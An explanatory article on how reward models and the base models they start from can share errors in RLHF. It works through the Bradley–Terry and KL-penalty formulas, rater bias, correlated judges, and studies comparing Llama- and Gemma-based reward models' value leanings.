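# Correlated errors between reward models and the base models they share data with

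## How reward models are built, and where they meet the base model

Correlated errors between a reward model and a base model are mistakes that both models make in the same direction on the same inputs. A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. A reward model scores answers, and its scores are meant to predict which answers people prefer. Developers use those scores to turn a base model into an assistant. The scores can correct the base model only on questions where the two models differ. Both models often start as the same network, and they learn from text and human judgements with common origins. They are therefore likely to make the same mistakes on some questions, and tuning leaves those mistakes unchanged or makes them more frequent.

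### The training sequence

The standard procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) traces the method's roots to economics, philosophy and optimal control as well as recent machine learning. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the best-known example, OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

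In pretraining, the first stage, a neural network processes a very large body of text, most of it from the web, and adjusts its weights (the numbers that determine what it computes) to get better at predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, an early paper from the AI company Anthropic, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) trained their models on 400 billion tokens, mostly filtered web pages and internet books. This stage trains the network to match the text, so if many pages repeat a false claim, a network that predicts those pages well gives the claim a high probability.

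The next step is instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning. People write good answers to sample requests, and the network learns to imitate them. Ouyang's team used about 13,000 prompts for this.

The third stage collects preference pairs, each consisting of two answers to one prompt and a label marking the better one. Lambert explains in *Preference Data* that comparisons are popular because people find it easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Ouyang's team hired about 40 contractors and showed them four to nine answers at a time to rank; a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. Most of the answers came from the instruction-tuned model itself. Lambert says pairs generally work best when the answers come from the model in training or a close relative. Human labels are expensive, so many teams use another language model's judgements instead. Outsiders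 don't know the balance between human and AI labels in the latest models.

In the fourth stage, a reward model learns to predict the labels, and in the fifth, its scores are used to tune the policy, the language model that developers want to improve. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. Ouyang's team ran this last stage on about 31,000 prompts without human labels, using the reward model in place of raters. Developers usually add a KL penalty, a term that lowers the reward as the policy moves away from the model it started from. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) set the penalty's strength, β, to 0.05 in their main training runs for *RewardBench 2*, a test suite for reward models.

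Best-of-N sampling is a simpler way to use the scores and changes no weights. A developer draws N answers from a model and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. Malik and colleagues drew 16 answers per prompt from one instruction-tuned model and let each of 113 reward models choose among them. If all 16 answers contain the same false claim, no reward model can remove it by choosing among them.

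Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on the preference pairs. The policy still depends on the pairs and the starting network, including their errors.

### From a language model to a score

The last layer of a language model turns the network's internal state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. To make a reward model, developers usually copy the network and replace that layer with one that returns a single number. The other layers keep their earlier weights until training on preference labels changes them. Ouyang and colleagues built their reward models this way from an instruction-tuned model. They used reward models of 6 billion parameters even for a policy of 175 billion, because training reward models of the larger size could be unstable. The copied network can therefore be a smaller model from the same family as the policy.

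Early Anthropic papers call a reward model a preference model. In the version Askell and colleagues described in 2021, an added "value head" computes the score from the network's state at the last token. They took the loss function from Christiano and colleagues (2017) and studied when learning from comparisons beats imitating good examples. Learning from comparisons did much better on tasks with a graded scale of quality, such as summarising an article, but the two methods did about equally well on tasks with only a right and a wrong answer, such as writing code that passes its tests.

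Askell and colleagues also added a training stage between pretraining and the human labels. In this stage, the preference model trained on millions of pairs from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia edits that undid vandalism. Large models then needed fewer human labels to reach a given accuracy. Using simple good-or-bad pairs in this stage led to higher accuracy than using ranked pairs, by about 5 points after training on 500 labelled pairs and 2 points after 5,000. The team attributed this to rankings being slow to unlearn, and a small experiment with synthetic data appeared to support that explanation. They were studying efficiency and did not look for shared errors, but if their explanation is right, a preference model can carry rankings from public web data into its later judgements.

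The step from labels to scores uses a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. For a prompt x and two answers A and B with scores r, the probability that a rater prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}, \qquad d = r(x,A) - r(x,B).$$

Suppose A scores 2.0 and B scores 1.0. The difference d is 1, and the predicted chance that a rater picks A is 1/(1 + 0.368), or about 73%. Scores of 7 and 6 would give the same 73%, since only the difference counts. A score therefore does not measure quality by itself, and Ouyang's team shifted their scores so that the contractors' own answers averaged zero.

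Training adjusts the network to make the observed labels as probable as possible. For each pair the loss is

$$L = \log\left(1 + e^{-(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})}\right).$$

In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B, so a surprising label changes the weights more. If a share p of raters prefer A, the slope of the average loss with respect to d is 1/(1 + e^(−d)) − p. The loss is lowest where the predicted probability equals p, at d = ln(p/(1 − p)). A well-fitted reward model thus reproduces the odds of the raters' choices, and truth affects its scores only as far as it affects those choices.

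### Random, systematic and shared errors

In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) asked GPT-3, the base model behind InstructGPT, what happens to people who crack their knuckles a lot. It answered that they may develop arthritis, a common misconception. Lin and colleagues call this an imitative falsehood, a false answer that has a high likelihood under the model's training text. They contrast it with multiplication errors, such as GPT-3's answer of 14812 for 1241 × 123 (the product is 152,643). A model that predicts human text more closely should make fewer multiplication errors but produce more imitative falsehoods.

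Suppose that raters compare two answers to the knuckle question, A (no arthritis) and B (arthritis). If all of them know the truth but one in ten clicks the wrong button, A wins 90% of the comparisons and, by the formula above, the reward model learns a gap of ln 9, about 2.2, in favour of A. This random error narrows the gap, but with enough labels A still scores higher. If instead seven raters in ten believe that knuckle cracking causes arthritis and nobody misclicks, A wins 30% of the time and the gap settles at about −0.85, in favour of B. This error is systematic because even ten times as many labels from the same people would only make that figure more precise.

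A reward model's error becomes a shared error when the base model has the same bias, as GPT-3 did. The base model already tends to write the worse response and the reward model scores it higher, so the reward gives the policy no reason to move towards the better response.

A systematic error is easier to notice when the base model does not share it. Lambert lists verbosity among the known biases in preference data. If the base model writes briefly and raters prefer length, tuning makes the answers longer, and a developer who compares the model before and after can see the change. If the base model shares the error, the answer is wrong both before and after tuning, so the comparison does not reveal it. Agreement among raters does not rule out a shared error either, because raters who all held the same false belief would agree perfectly. Ouyang's contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of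 the time, a figure that reflects both slips and differences of taste.

Most people in a profession can be wrong about something they ought to know. In *Neuromyths in Education*, a survey of teachers by Dekker and colleagues, 93% of UK respondents and 96% of Dutch ones wrongly agreed that people learn better when they receive information in their preferred "learning style". A later review, *Interventions to Dispel Neuromyths in Educational Settings*, cites research on surveys from 2012 to 2020 that found no decline in such beliefs among educators. These figures don't measure error rates among data labellers, but they make the example's seven in ten look less far-fetched.

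On *TruthfulQA*, the best GPT-3 set-up answered 58% of the 817 questions truthfully, against 94% for a human participant, and larger models generally did worse than smaller ones. But Lin and colleagues wrote the questions to elicit false answers from models, and 437 of them were left after discarding those GPT-3 consistently got right. Within months, Askell and colleagues found that a prompt of polite, accurate sample conversations seemed to reverse the trend with size, and concluded that the phenomenon was "not a difficult alignment challenge on its own". *Safetywashing* (2024) later raised the question of whether truthfulness benchmarks merely track general capability. The old percentages are therefore a poor guide to current models. The prompting result also suggests that the larger models had learned many of the correct answers along with the misconceptions. If so, the answers a model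 gives after training with a reward model depend largely on which of the two the reward model scores higher.

### Facts and leanings

The knuckle question has a correct answer, so anyone with a reliable source can establish that both models are wrong. But checking factual answers may still involve language models. For the factuality questions in *RewardBench 2*, Malik and colleagues accepted a label when two language models independently agreed on it and spot-checked examples by hand, so an error that both judges made could go undetected.

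Other questions have no correct answer. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that scored one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever. One gave its highest scores to variants of "Love" and the other to variants of "Freedom". Each model leans toward a value, which is not the same kind of mistake as the arthritis answer. Calling that leaning an error requires some other standard, such as what people would want on reflection.

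That standard is hard to define. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* notes that people's preferences drift during and after labelling, depend on how the question is framed, and have many dimensions, which the reward reduces to one number. Some questions involve both correctness and preference. "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven right answers, and *RewardBench 2* includes questions of this kind to test whether a reward model's preferences among right answers are smaller than its preference for right over wrong. A strong preference for "red" would count against the model, even though "red" is correct. Where only preferences are involved, a researcher can show that two models lean the same way without being able to show that either is wrong.

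### Where the errors can enter

The reward model and the base model can come to share errors or leanings in four places, and a change in one place does not necessarily affect the others.

- The starting weights: the reward model and the policy often begin as copies of one pretrained network or of close relatives, and both then carry what that network learned from its text.
- The raters' judgements: people who label answers may hold the same misconceptions as the people who wrote the web pages, and the reward model learns to predict their choices.
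- The candidate answers: raters mostly compare answers from the policy or its relatives, so when both answers in a pair contain the same mistake, the label carries no information against it.
- AI-written labels or text: when a language model does the rating, or writes the examples that other models imitate, its own errors can pass into the reward model and the policy alike.

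## Why a reward cannot remove an error it shares

However an error enters the reward model, its effect on the tuned policy depends on how the reward model scores the wrong answer relative to the right one. A short formula gives the size of the effect.

### The tuned policy

Let π₀(y|x) be the probability that the starting model gives answer y to prompt x, and π(y|x) the probability after tuning. Developers who use a KL penalty look for the π that maximises

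$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

The second term, the KL penalty, contains the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(π/π₀) over answers drawn from the tuned policy. The divergence is zero if the policy and the starting model give identical probabilities, and it grows as the policy concentrates on answers that the starting model seldom gives.

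An appendix to *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), a paper on training without a separate reward model, derives the solution for any reward function. Dividing the objective by −β turns it into a quantity to minimise, the average of log(π/π₀) − r/β. Now define

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_0(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Let π\* be the policy that multiplies each starting probability by exp(score/β), then divides by Z(x) so that the probabilities add up to 1. The quantity to minimise is then KL(π‖π\*) − log Z(x). The log Z(x) term does not depend on π, and the KL term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π\*, so the best policy is π\*.

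For a right answer A and a wrong answer B to the same prompt, Z(x) cancels and the log-odds are

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \log\frac{\pi_0(A)}{\pi_0(B)} + \frac{r(A)-r(B)}{\beta}.$$

The reward model affects the choice between A and B only through the score gap r(A) − r(B). If the gap is zero, tuning leaves the odds of A over B unchanged, even if they were wrong. Training directly on preference pairs has the same optimum if the Bradley–Terry model describes the raters, so skipping the reward model does not avoid the problem.

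*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) points out that the formula cannot create an answer the starting model rules out, because it multiplies starting probabilities. Language models rarely give an answer a probability of exactly zero, but a very small probability causes nearly the same problem. If A starts at one in a million and β is 0.5, a score gap of 1 in A's favour raises its probability to about seven in a million. A would need a gap of about 7 to reach even odds.

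### How large the error has to be

In the knuckle question, the starting model gives A (no arthritis) a probability of 0.3 and B (arthritis) a probability of 0.7, so the log-odds of A are ln(0.3/0.7), or −0.85. If β is 0.5 and a reward model without errors scores A higher than B by 1, tuning adds 1/0.5 = 2 to the log-odds. This raises them to 1.15 and the probability of A to 0.76.

Now suppose the reward model overrates B. The table shows the result for errors of different sizes, with best-of-N sampling (N = 4) in the last column for comparison.

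| Error towards B | Score gap in favour of A | Probability of A after tuning | Probability of A, best of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1.3 | −0.3 | 0.19 | 0.01 |

An error of 1 cancels the true gap, so the policy keeps its starting probabilities. An error of 1.3 makes the policy worse than the base model. With an error of 0.5 in the same direction as the base model's mistake, tuning still raises A from 0.30 to 0.54, so a reward that shares only part of the mistake can still partly correct it. In this example, any error below about 0.58 makes A the more probable answer, and any error between 0.58 and 1 leaves B ahead but by less than before.

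The claim that a reward cannot remove an error it shares holds only if the reward model and the base model both lean towards the wrong answer on the same prompts, and the reward model's error is at least as large as the true gap in reward between the right and wrong answers. If the two models make mistakes on different prompts, tuning can correct the base model's mistakes but may introduce the reward model's. If the reward model overrates the right answer, tuning corrects too strongly, which does little harm on a factual question but can overshoot on a matter of taste.

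These conditions do not depend on β, which determines how far the policy moves. The sign of the score gap determines the direction. Best-of-N sampling depends only on the sign, because it selects the highest-scoring sample regardless of the margin. With four samples, an error of 0.5 does not change the selection, but once the error exceeds 1, A is selected only if all four samples are A, which has a probability of 0.3⁴, or about 0.01.

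The derivation also treats each prompt separately and assumes that the policy can assign any probabilities to its answers. A real network uses the same weights for every prompt, so training on other medical questions may shift its answer about knuckles in either direction, regardless of how the reward model scores that answer.

### When the score contains the base model's own probabilities

The worked example simply posited an error in the reward. One way to get such an error is for the score to rise with the starting model's own probability for an answer. Split the score into a useful part u and a multiple λ of that log-probability:

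$$r(x,y) = u(x,y) + \lambda \log \pi_0(y|x).$$

Putting this into the formula for the tuned policy gives

$$\pi^*(y|x) \propto \pi_0(y|x)^{\,1+\lambda/\beta}\; e^{u(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The exponent is above 1 whenever λ is positive, so tuning exaggerates whatever the starting model already favoured. With λ and β both at 0.5, the exponent is 2. With no other signal, odds of 7 to 3 in favour of B become 49 to 9, and the probability of B rises from 0.70 to about 0.84.

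With a useful signal of 1 in favour of A, tuning brings A to 0.58, whereas an accurate reward model would have brought it to 0.76. The λ term is then an ordinary error towards B, of size 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.42. This error grows with the starting model's confidence in B, so it does the most damage where the base model is most confidently wrong. If B had started at 0.95, the same λ would produce an error of 1.47, which is larger than the useful signal, and tuning would lower A from 0.05 to about 0.02.

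Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, derived this exponent, writing α for λ, to explain why tuned models give such uniform answers. They hypothesize that raters prefer familiar text, and they measure familiarity by the base model's log-probability. Ratings of answers matched for correctness supported a positive λ. When many answers are equally good, as with jokes about coffee, u is the same for all of them and cancels, leaving only the exponent. The policy then converges on the few jokes that had the highest probability under the base model. *Verbalized Sampling* describes familiarity in such cases as a tiebreaker. The same mechanism raised B in the knuckle example, although here none of the answers need be false.

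The effect is not always harmful. In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) studied the pure case, where λ is 1, u is zero, and the score is just the starting model's log-probability. They acknowledge that such training cannot create information the model lacks, but it can help if right answers are already more probable than wrong ones. When they sampled solutions to mathematics problems from Phi-3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, the correct ones tended to have higher likelihood. Across seven models and six tasks, drawing 50 answers and keeping the most probable one often beat the usual method of taking the most likely token at each step. Rewarding a model for agreeing with its own majority answer relies on a similar assumption. On the knuckle question, however, the wrong answer is more probable, and with β at 0.5 the pure case would raise the probability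 of B from 0.70 to 0.93.

A real reward model won't contain an exact multiple of log π₀. It may also be built from a different base model than the policy. The extra term is then the log-probability of that other model, and the exaggeration depends on how closely the two models' probabilities agree.

### Why more labels do not help

More labels from the same people average out random errors but not systematic ones, and a simple model gives the size of what remains. Suppose each rater's estimate of the gap between A and B equals the true gap, plus an error b common to all raters, plus a personal error with mean zero and variance σ². If the personal errors are independent, the average over m raters has an expected squared error of

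$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{m}.$$

Suppose all raters share a bias b of 1.3 towards B, and each rater also has an independent personal error with standard deviation σ = 2. With one rater, the expected squared error is 1.69 from the shared bias plus 4 from the personal error, so the personal error dominates. Averaging 100 raters reduces the personal part to 0.04 but leaves the shared part at 1.69, and adding more raters can reduce only the 0.04.

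*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) similarly divides the tuned policy's difference from human writers into two terms, measuring that difference by the chance that two draws give the same answer. The first term comes from limited data and imperfect training, and it can vanish as the data grow if the network is large enough and training works well. The second is the difference between the optimum π\* and the human target, and it can remain even with unlimited data. The paper presents this split as an accounting identity and does not establish how large the second term is in practice.

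Across many questions, common errors appear as correlation, since the judges tend to be wrong about the same ones. If m judges' errors have equal variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their average is σ²(1 + (m−1)ρ)/m. A panel of n independent judges would have variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

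As the number of judges m grows, the equivalent number of independent judges approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it. With a correlation ρ of 0.5, three judges are equivalent to 1.5 independent ones, nine to 1.8, and no panel to more than 2. Even a correlation of 0.1 limits a panel to the equivalent of 10 independent judges.

The result long predates language models. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and called the upper bounds on precision "remarkably low". *RoPoLL* (2026), a paper on panels of LLM judges, calls the ceiling of 1/ρ a saturation law. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applies the survey statistician Leslie Kish's formula to whether each judge was right or wrong on each item. At 0.39, the average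 correlation on one dataset, nine judges are worth about 2.2 independent votes. The formula assumes that all pairs are about equally correlated, but a calculation without that assumption gave nearly the same figure.

The formula misses shared errors that are the same size on every question, because a correlation measures only whether errors rise and fall together. If all the judges overrate long answers by the same amount, ρ can be low and the effective number of votes high, yet the average is as biased as any single judge. A low ρ is therefore good evidence against errors that vary together from question to question, but it doesn't rule out a uniform bias.

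### Which biases a reward can absorb

Annotators share some biases and differ in others. In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) work out which of these biases can end up in a tuned model. They consider an attribute that an answer either has or lacks, such as a certain kind of name in the signature. Annotator k votes as if answers with the attribute scored θₖ higher than they deserve. This bias θₖ is the average bias of all annotators, θ̄, plus the annotator's own deviation, εₖ, and the deviations sum to zero.

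A reward model computes its score from only the prompt and the answer. The average bias θ̄ can become part of that score because it adds the same amount to every answer with the attribute. The deviations from θ̄ depend on who cast the vote, which is information that neither the reward model nor the policy receives, so no score or policy can reproduce them unless they are all zero. This result, their Proposition 5, explains why disagreement among raters is less dangerous than their average bias.

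If the reward of every answer with the attribute rises by c and every annotator's bias towards the attribute falls by c, the predicted probability of every vote stays the same. The votes therefore determine the differences between annotators' biases but not their average bias. No quantity of labels from these annotators can show whether the attribute makes answers better or everyone is biased towards it. This ambiguity matters for the policy because moving c into the reward multiplies the odds of an answer with the attribute, against the same answer without it, by exp(c/β), which is 7.4 when c is 1 and β is 0.5.

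The proposition concerns what a policy could absorb, and Ferrara and colleagues tested what a policy does absorb in training. They added signatures to the answers in an existing preference dataset and simulated 60 annotators who, on average, favoured names associated with women. Their starting model, a half-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, gave such names a probability of 0.50. Standard training on the preference pairs raised this to 0.96. A training method designed for disagreement between groups of annotators removed only 4 to 18% of the shifts that the planted biases caused, because groups that share a bias do not disagree about it. Their own method, which gives each annotator a separate bias parameter, removed 81 to 95%.

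That is a good result for a bias that the starting model lacks. But someone has to name the attribute in advance, and by default the method returns the policy to the starting model's rate, which keeps any bias that model already had. For a shared error, this default only prevents amplification. Reducing the error requires information from outside the votes. Ferrara and colleagues suggest either a chosen target rate or a small set of judgements from annotators known to be unbiased.

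Results with real annotators were more mixed. In MultiPref, a dataset with votes from 227 people, the labels favoured longer answers and answers with Markdown formatting about equally. Standard training made the small model's answers 96 tokens longer, an increase of a third, but raised the share with Markdown by only 3.5 percentage points, less than the measurement uncertainty. The model had still learned the preference for Markdown, which showed up in its implicit reward (the score calculated from how its probabilities changed). A shared bias in the labels therefore may not visibly change the answers, at least in training runs of this length.

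### A perfect reward and a biased starting model

So far the trouble has come from errors in the reward. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, showed that the KL penalty passes on the starting model's bias even if the reward model represents human preferences perfectly. Their standard is that the policy should give answers in the proportions in which people prefer them. With β at 1, the probability of A in a choice between A and B is

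$$p_{\text{tuned}}(A) = \frac{p_0(A)\,p_r(A)}{p_0(A)\,p_r(A)+p_0(B)\,p_r(B)},$$

where p₀ is the starting model's share for each answer and pᵣ is the share of people who prefer it. The two shares agree after tuning only if the starting model was indifferent between A and B.

Suppose 70% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and the starting model gives A a probability of 0.3 and B 0.7. The product of preference and starting probability is 0.21 for both answers, so the tuned policy splits 50–50. If the starting model gave A only 0.01, the tuned policy would give it about 0.02, although most people prefer it. An answer that starts at 0 stays at 0. Xiao and colleagues call this preference collapse. In their experiments with Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, two open-weight models from Meta, the starting model's shares were mostly close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's were more evenly spread. They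 suspect that differences in length are one reason, since a long answer's probability is the product of many token probabilities and so is far lower than a short answer's.

Replacing the KL divergence with other common measures of distance does not remove the bias, because the starting probabilities remain in the formula. Stopping training early reduces the bias but does not change the biased target. Xiao and colleagues propose dropping the starting model from the penalty and rewarding variety in the answers, which makes the optimum match the reward model's proportions. On OPT-1.3B, the simplest version produced largely meaningless text, with a perplexity (a measure of how improbable the text is per token) of over 2,300, against about 7 for the standard method. They restored fluency by using the starting model to mark which answers count as normal text. With that change, their measure of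 the mismatch between policy and reward model fell by 29% on Llama-2-7B and 41% on OPT-1.3B.

A developer can also weaken the starting model's influence by lowering β. On a question of taste, this creates a different distortion, because a policy trained with no penalty would always give the majority's answer, even if only 51% of people prefer it. On a factual question, the developer wants the policy to concentrate on the favoured answer, provided that the reward model favours the right one. In the knuckle example, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the probability of A from 0.76 to above 0.99 if the reward is accurate. If the reward has an error of 1.3 towards B, the same change lowers the probability of A from 0.19 to 0.02.

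## Llama and Gemma reward models trained on the same preferences

If a reward model's scores rise with the probabilities of the network it started from, tuning exaggerates the tendencies that network already had. A researcher can test whether real reward models behave this way by training two of them from different base models on the same preference pairs. Because the labels are identical, any systematic difference between the scores has to come from the starting networks. Christian and colleagues ran this experiment in 2026 with Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, two families of open-weight models, after finding differences between the families in reward models that other developers had published.

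### Scoring every word as an answer

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as a reply to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Llama 3 has about 128,000 tokens and Gemma about 256,000, including word fragments, emoji and pieces of computer code. This method, exhaustive token search, is certain to find the highest-scoring one-token answer, which sampling might miss. They used one-token replies because the number of possible answers grows exponentially with length, making it impossible to score every longer answer.

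One developer trained the "Love" and "Freedom" models found in this search on the same preference data, starting from Gemma for the first and Llama for the second. Their ranked lists differ less than the top entries suggest. The Llama-based model scored "freedom" at 3.36 and "LOVE", in fourth place, at 3.25. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this 0.11 gap predicts that about 53% of raters would choose "freedom" over "LOVE".

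The statistical evidence in 2025 for an effect of the base model was weak. Across ten public reward models, the choice of base model on its own accounted for about a quarter of the variance in how differently two models ranked the tokens. But when Christian and colleagues added each model's developer, size and position on the leaderboard of RewardBench (the forerunner of *RewardBench 2*) to the analysis, leaderboard position accounted for most of that effect, and the base model's remaining effect was not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

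The 2026 paper used word lists from psychology to quantify an impression about "love" and "freedom". The lists cover agency words, which concern an individual's goals (such as "success" and "ability"), and communion words, which concern relationships with others (such as "family" and "friendship"). The published dictionary contains stems, such as "achiev\*" for "achieve" and "achiever". The team completed the stems by hand because a program would have counted "winter" as a form of "win". This gave 963 words, including 162 nouns. For each reward model and prompt, the team took the median rank of the words in each list.

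### Ten public reward models

Six of the ten models in the 2026 survey started from Llama 3 and four from Gemma 2. Christian and colleagues gave each model 54 versions of the question. Half asked for the best thing and half for the worst, with small changes of wording such as "in the world" in place of "ever". On the positive questions, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. On the negative questions, both differences reversed. The reversal rules out the simpler explanation that one family gives agency words high scores whatever the question.

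The differences had a Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43, so the two families' averages were about 0.4 standard deviations apart. Two normal distributions that far apart overlap a good deal, and a random draw from the higher one exceeds a random draw from the lower one about 61% of the time.

Among the ten highest-scoring tokens, the Gemma-based models had an average of five communion words and no agency words. The Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words, so they lean towards agency only in comparison with the Gemma-based models. Christian and colleagues expect policies tuned on these scores to differ in the same way, but they did not tune any to check.

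A repeat of the survey used a second dictionary, which covers five moral themes. On the positive questions, the Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, and the Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference on care clearly reversed on the negative questions. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the family that ranked the words higher as the best thing also ranked them higher as the worst thing. That looks more like a general tendency to score those words highly than a difference in values, so the agency and communion result is firmer.

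A survey of public reward models can't isolate the effect of the base model. The ten models came from five developers who used different data and methods. Model size also differed between the families, since three of the four Gemma-based models had 27 billion parameters and none of the Llama-based ones had more than 8 billion.

### From reward scores back to the pretrained models

If the leaning comes from the starting models, it should appear in their word probabilities before any reward training. Christian and colleagues compared Gemma 2 2B with Llama 3.2 3B on the 82 listed nouns that appear in both vocabularies. Gemma and Llama differed in the same way as the reward models, including the reversal on negative questions, in both their pretrained and instruction-tuned versions.

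A second analysis treats the difference between two language models as if it were a reward. The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each starting probability by exp(r/β) and rescales. Anyone who knows the starting model π₁ and the finished model π₂ can run that formula backwards and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_2(y|x)}{\pi_1(y|x)} + c(x).$$

The term c(x) is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it does not affect their ranking. The formula applies even if nobody tuned π₁ into π₂. With Gemma as π₁ and Llama as π₂, it gives the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama, which is highest for the words that Llama favours most relative to Gemma.

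Christian and colleagues use β for the inverse of the KL penalty's strength. Their β multiplies the reward in the exponent, so a β of 2 in their notation is a KL penalty of strength 0.5. Their printed formula for the implicit reward has β in front of the logarithm, where their definition would give 1/β. This slip doesn't change the ranking, because it only multiplies all the scores by the same positive number.

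The raw log-ratio has a practical flaw. Suppose Llama gives "Freedom" a probability of 0.4 and Gemma gives it 0.1. The log-ratio is ln 4, about 1.4. Now take a meaningless fragment to which Llama gives one chance in a billion and Gemma one in a trillion. Its log-ratio is ln 1000, about 6.9, so it would rank far above "Freedom" although neither model would ever write it. The team therefore weighted each log-ratio by the average of the two probabilities:

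$$\text{score}(y) = \tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q - \log p),$$

where p is the probability under the first model and q under the second. "Freedom" now scores about 0.35 and the fragment practically zero.

To test the measure on a known difference, they fine-tuned a copy of Gemma to answer questions about the best thing with one of ten words, such as "obedience" and "hierarchy", then checked which of eight candidate scores recovered those words. The weighted score did as well as any, and swapping the two models reverses its ranking.

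The score ranked "Freedom" first out of more than 85,000 tokens when applied to Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. "Love" ranked second to last, just above a formatting mark. The team then compared every instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model (2 to 27 billion parameters) with seven Llama 3 models (1 to 70 billion). "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairs. These pairs are not independent tests, because they involve only ten models answering one question, and models in a family share much of their training. The gap also tended to widen with model size. This may partly reflect confidence, because the weighting gives a larger score to a model that puts most of its probability on a single word.

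### Identical pairs, different starting networks

For the controlled runs, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B. They trained both on the same preference pairs, with the same Bradley–Terry loss and settings, for two passes through the data. The Skywork dataset had about 77,000 pairs, and they drew sets of 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 pairs from another dataset, Unified Feedback. They saved a copy of each model every 1,000 steps and ran the token search on it.

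On the Skywork data, the gap between the Llama and Gemma models was widest at the start and narrowed over the first four checkpoints. The Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and lowered them for communion words such as "neighbors", while the Llama-based model did the opposite. The rankings settled about a third of the way through training, but a gap remained. Each step used 16 pairs, so the rankings settled after roughly 50,000 pairs, before either model had gone through the dataset once.

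| Reward models compared | Preference pairs | Agency–communion gap after training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama and Gemma | 13,000 to 53,000 | Remained, smaller with more data |
| Llama and Gemma | 77,000 | Narrowed early, then stabilised |
| Llama and Gemma | 106,000 | Nearly closed |
| Qwen against Llama or Gemma | up to 106,000 | Remained |
| Llama and Gemma, regularised | over 630,000 | Remained large |

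The amount of preference data affected the difference between the Llama and Gemma reward models, but the source of the data had little effect. Christian and colleagues estimate that it takes at least 100,000 preference pairs to overcome the difference.

The last two rows of the table count against treating 100,000 as a general threshold. Reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B leaned even more strongly towards communion than Gemma's. On the Skywork data, that leaning did not shrink during training and may have grown. The regularised models, which include the "Love" and "Freedom" pair, kept the layer that predicts the next token and were trained with a penalty to preserve the network's ability to generate text. This penalty could also preserve the base model's leanings, so these models show that a gap can survive 630,000 pairs, but not that it would under ordinary training.

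The runs do not show why more data helped. Every run made two passes through its data, so the model trained on 106,000 pairs also trained for eight times as many steps as the one trained on 13,000. All the runs used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and keeps the original weights fixed. Full training might erase a leaning sooner.

The content of the pairs may matter more than their number. Unlike the policy's objective, the Bradley–Terry loss has no term that keeps a reward model near its starting point. If the data included many comparisons of "love" with "freedom", the scores should come to match the raters' odds, whichever network they started from. General preference data probably contains few such comparisons, in which case the scores depend on how each network generalises from pairs about other things. The planted "obedience" model was trained on only 360 examples, repeated 50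 times, and afterwards answered every test question with one of the ten chosen words. It was a language model imitating answers rather than a reward model learning from comparisons, but the result suggests that a small set of labels aimed at a known leaning might change that leaning more than 100,000 general ones.

Malik and colleagues found that reward models also give slightly higher scores to text from their own base model's family, an inherited tendency that persisted when the preference data changed.

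### How far the result reaches

One-word answers are a narrow test, because a reward model that scores "freedom" above "family" may not favour a long answer that advises independence over one that advises staying close to relatives. In 2025, Christian and colleagues tested longer answers using an optimisation method that swaps tokens to raise or lower the score, and found patterns similar to those for single words. However, they began that search with a Gemma-based model and did not use it to compare model families.

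The in-house reward models had only 2 to 3 billion parameters. The public models extend the finding to 27 billion parameters and the probability comparison to 70 billion, but neither extension comes from a controlled training run.

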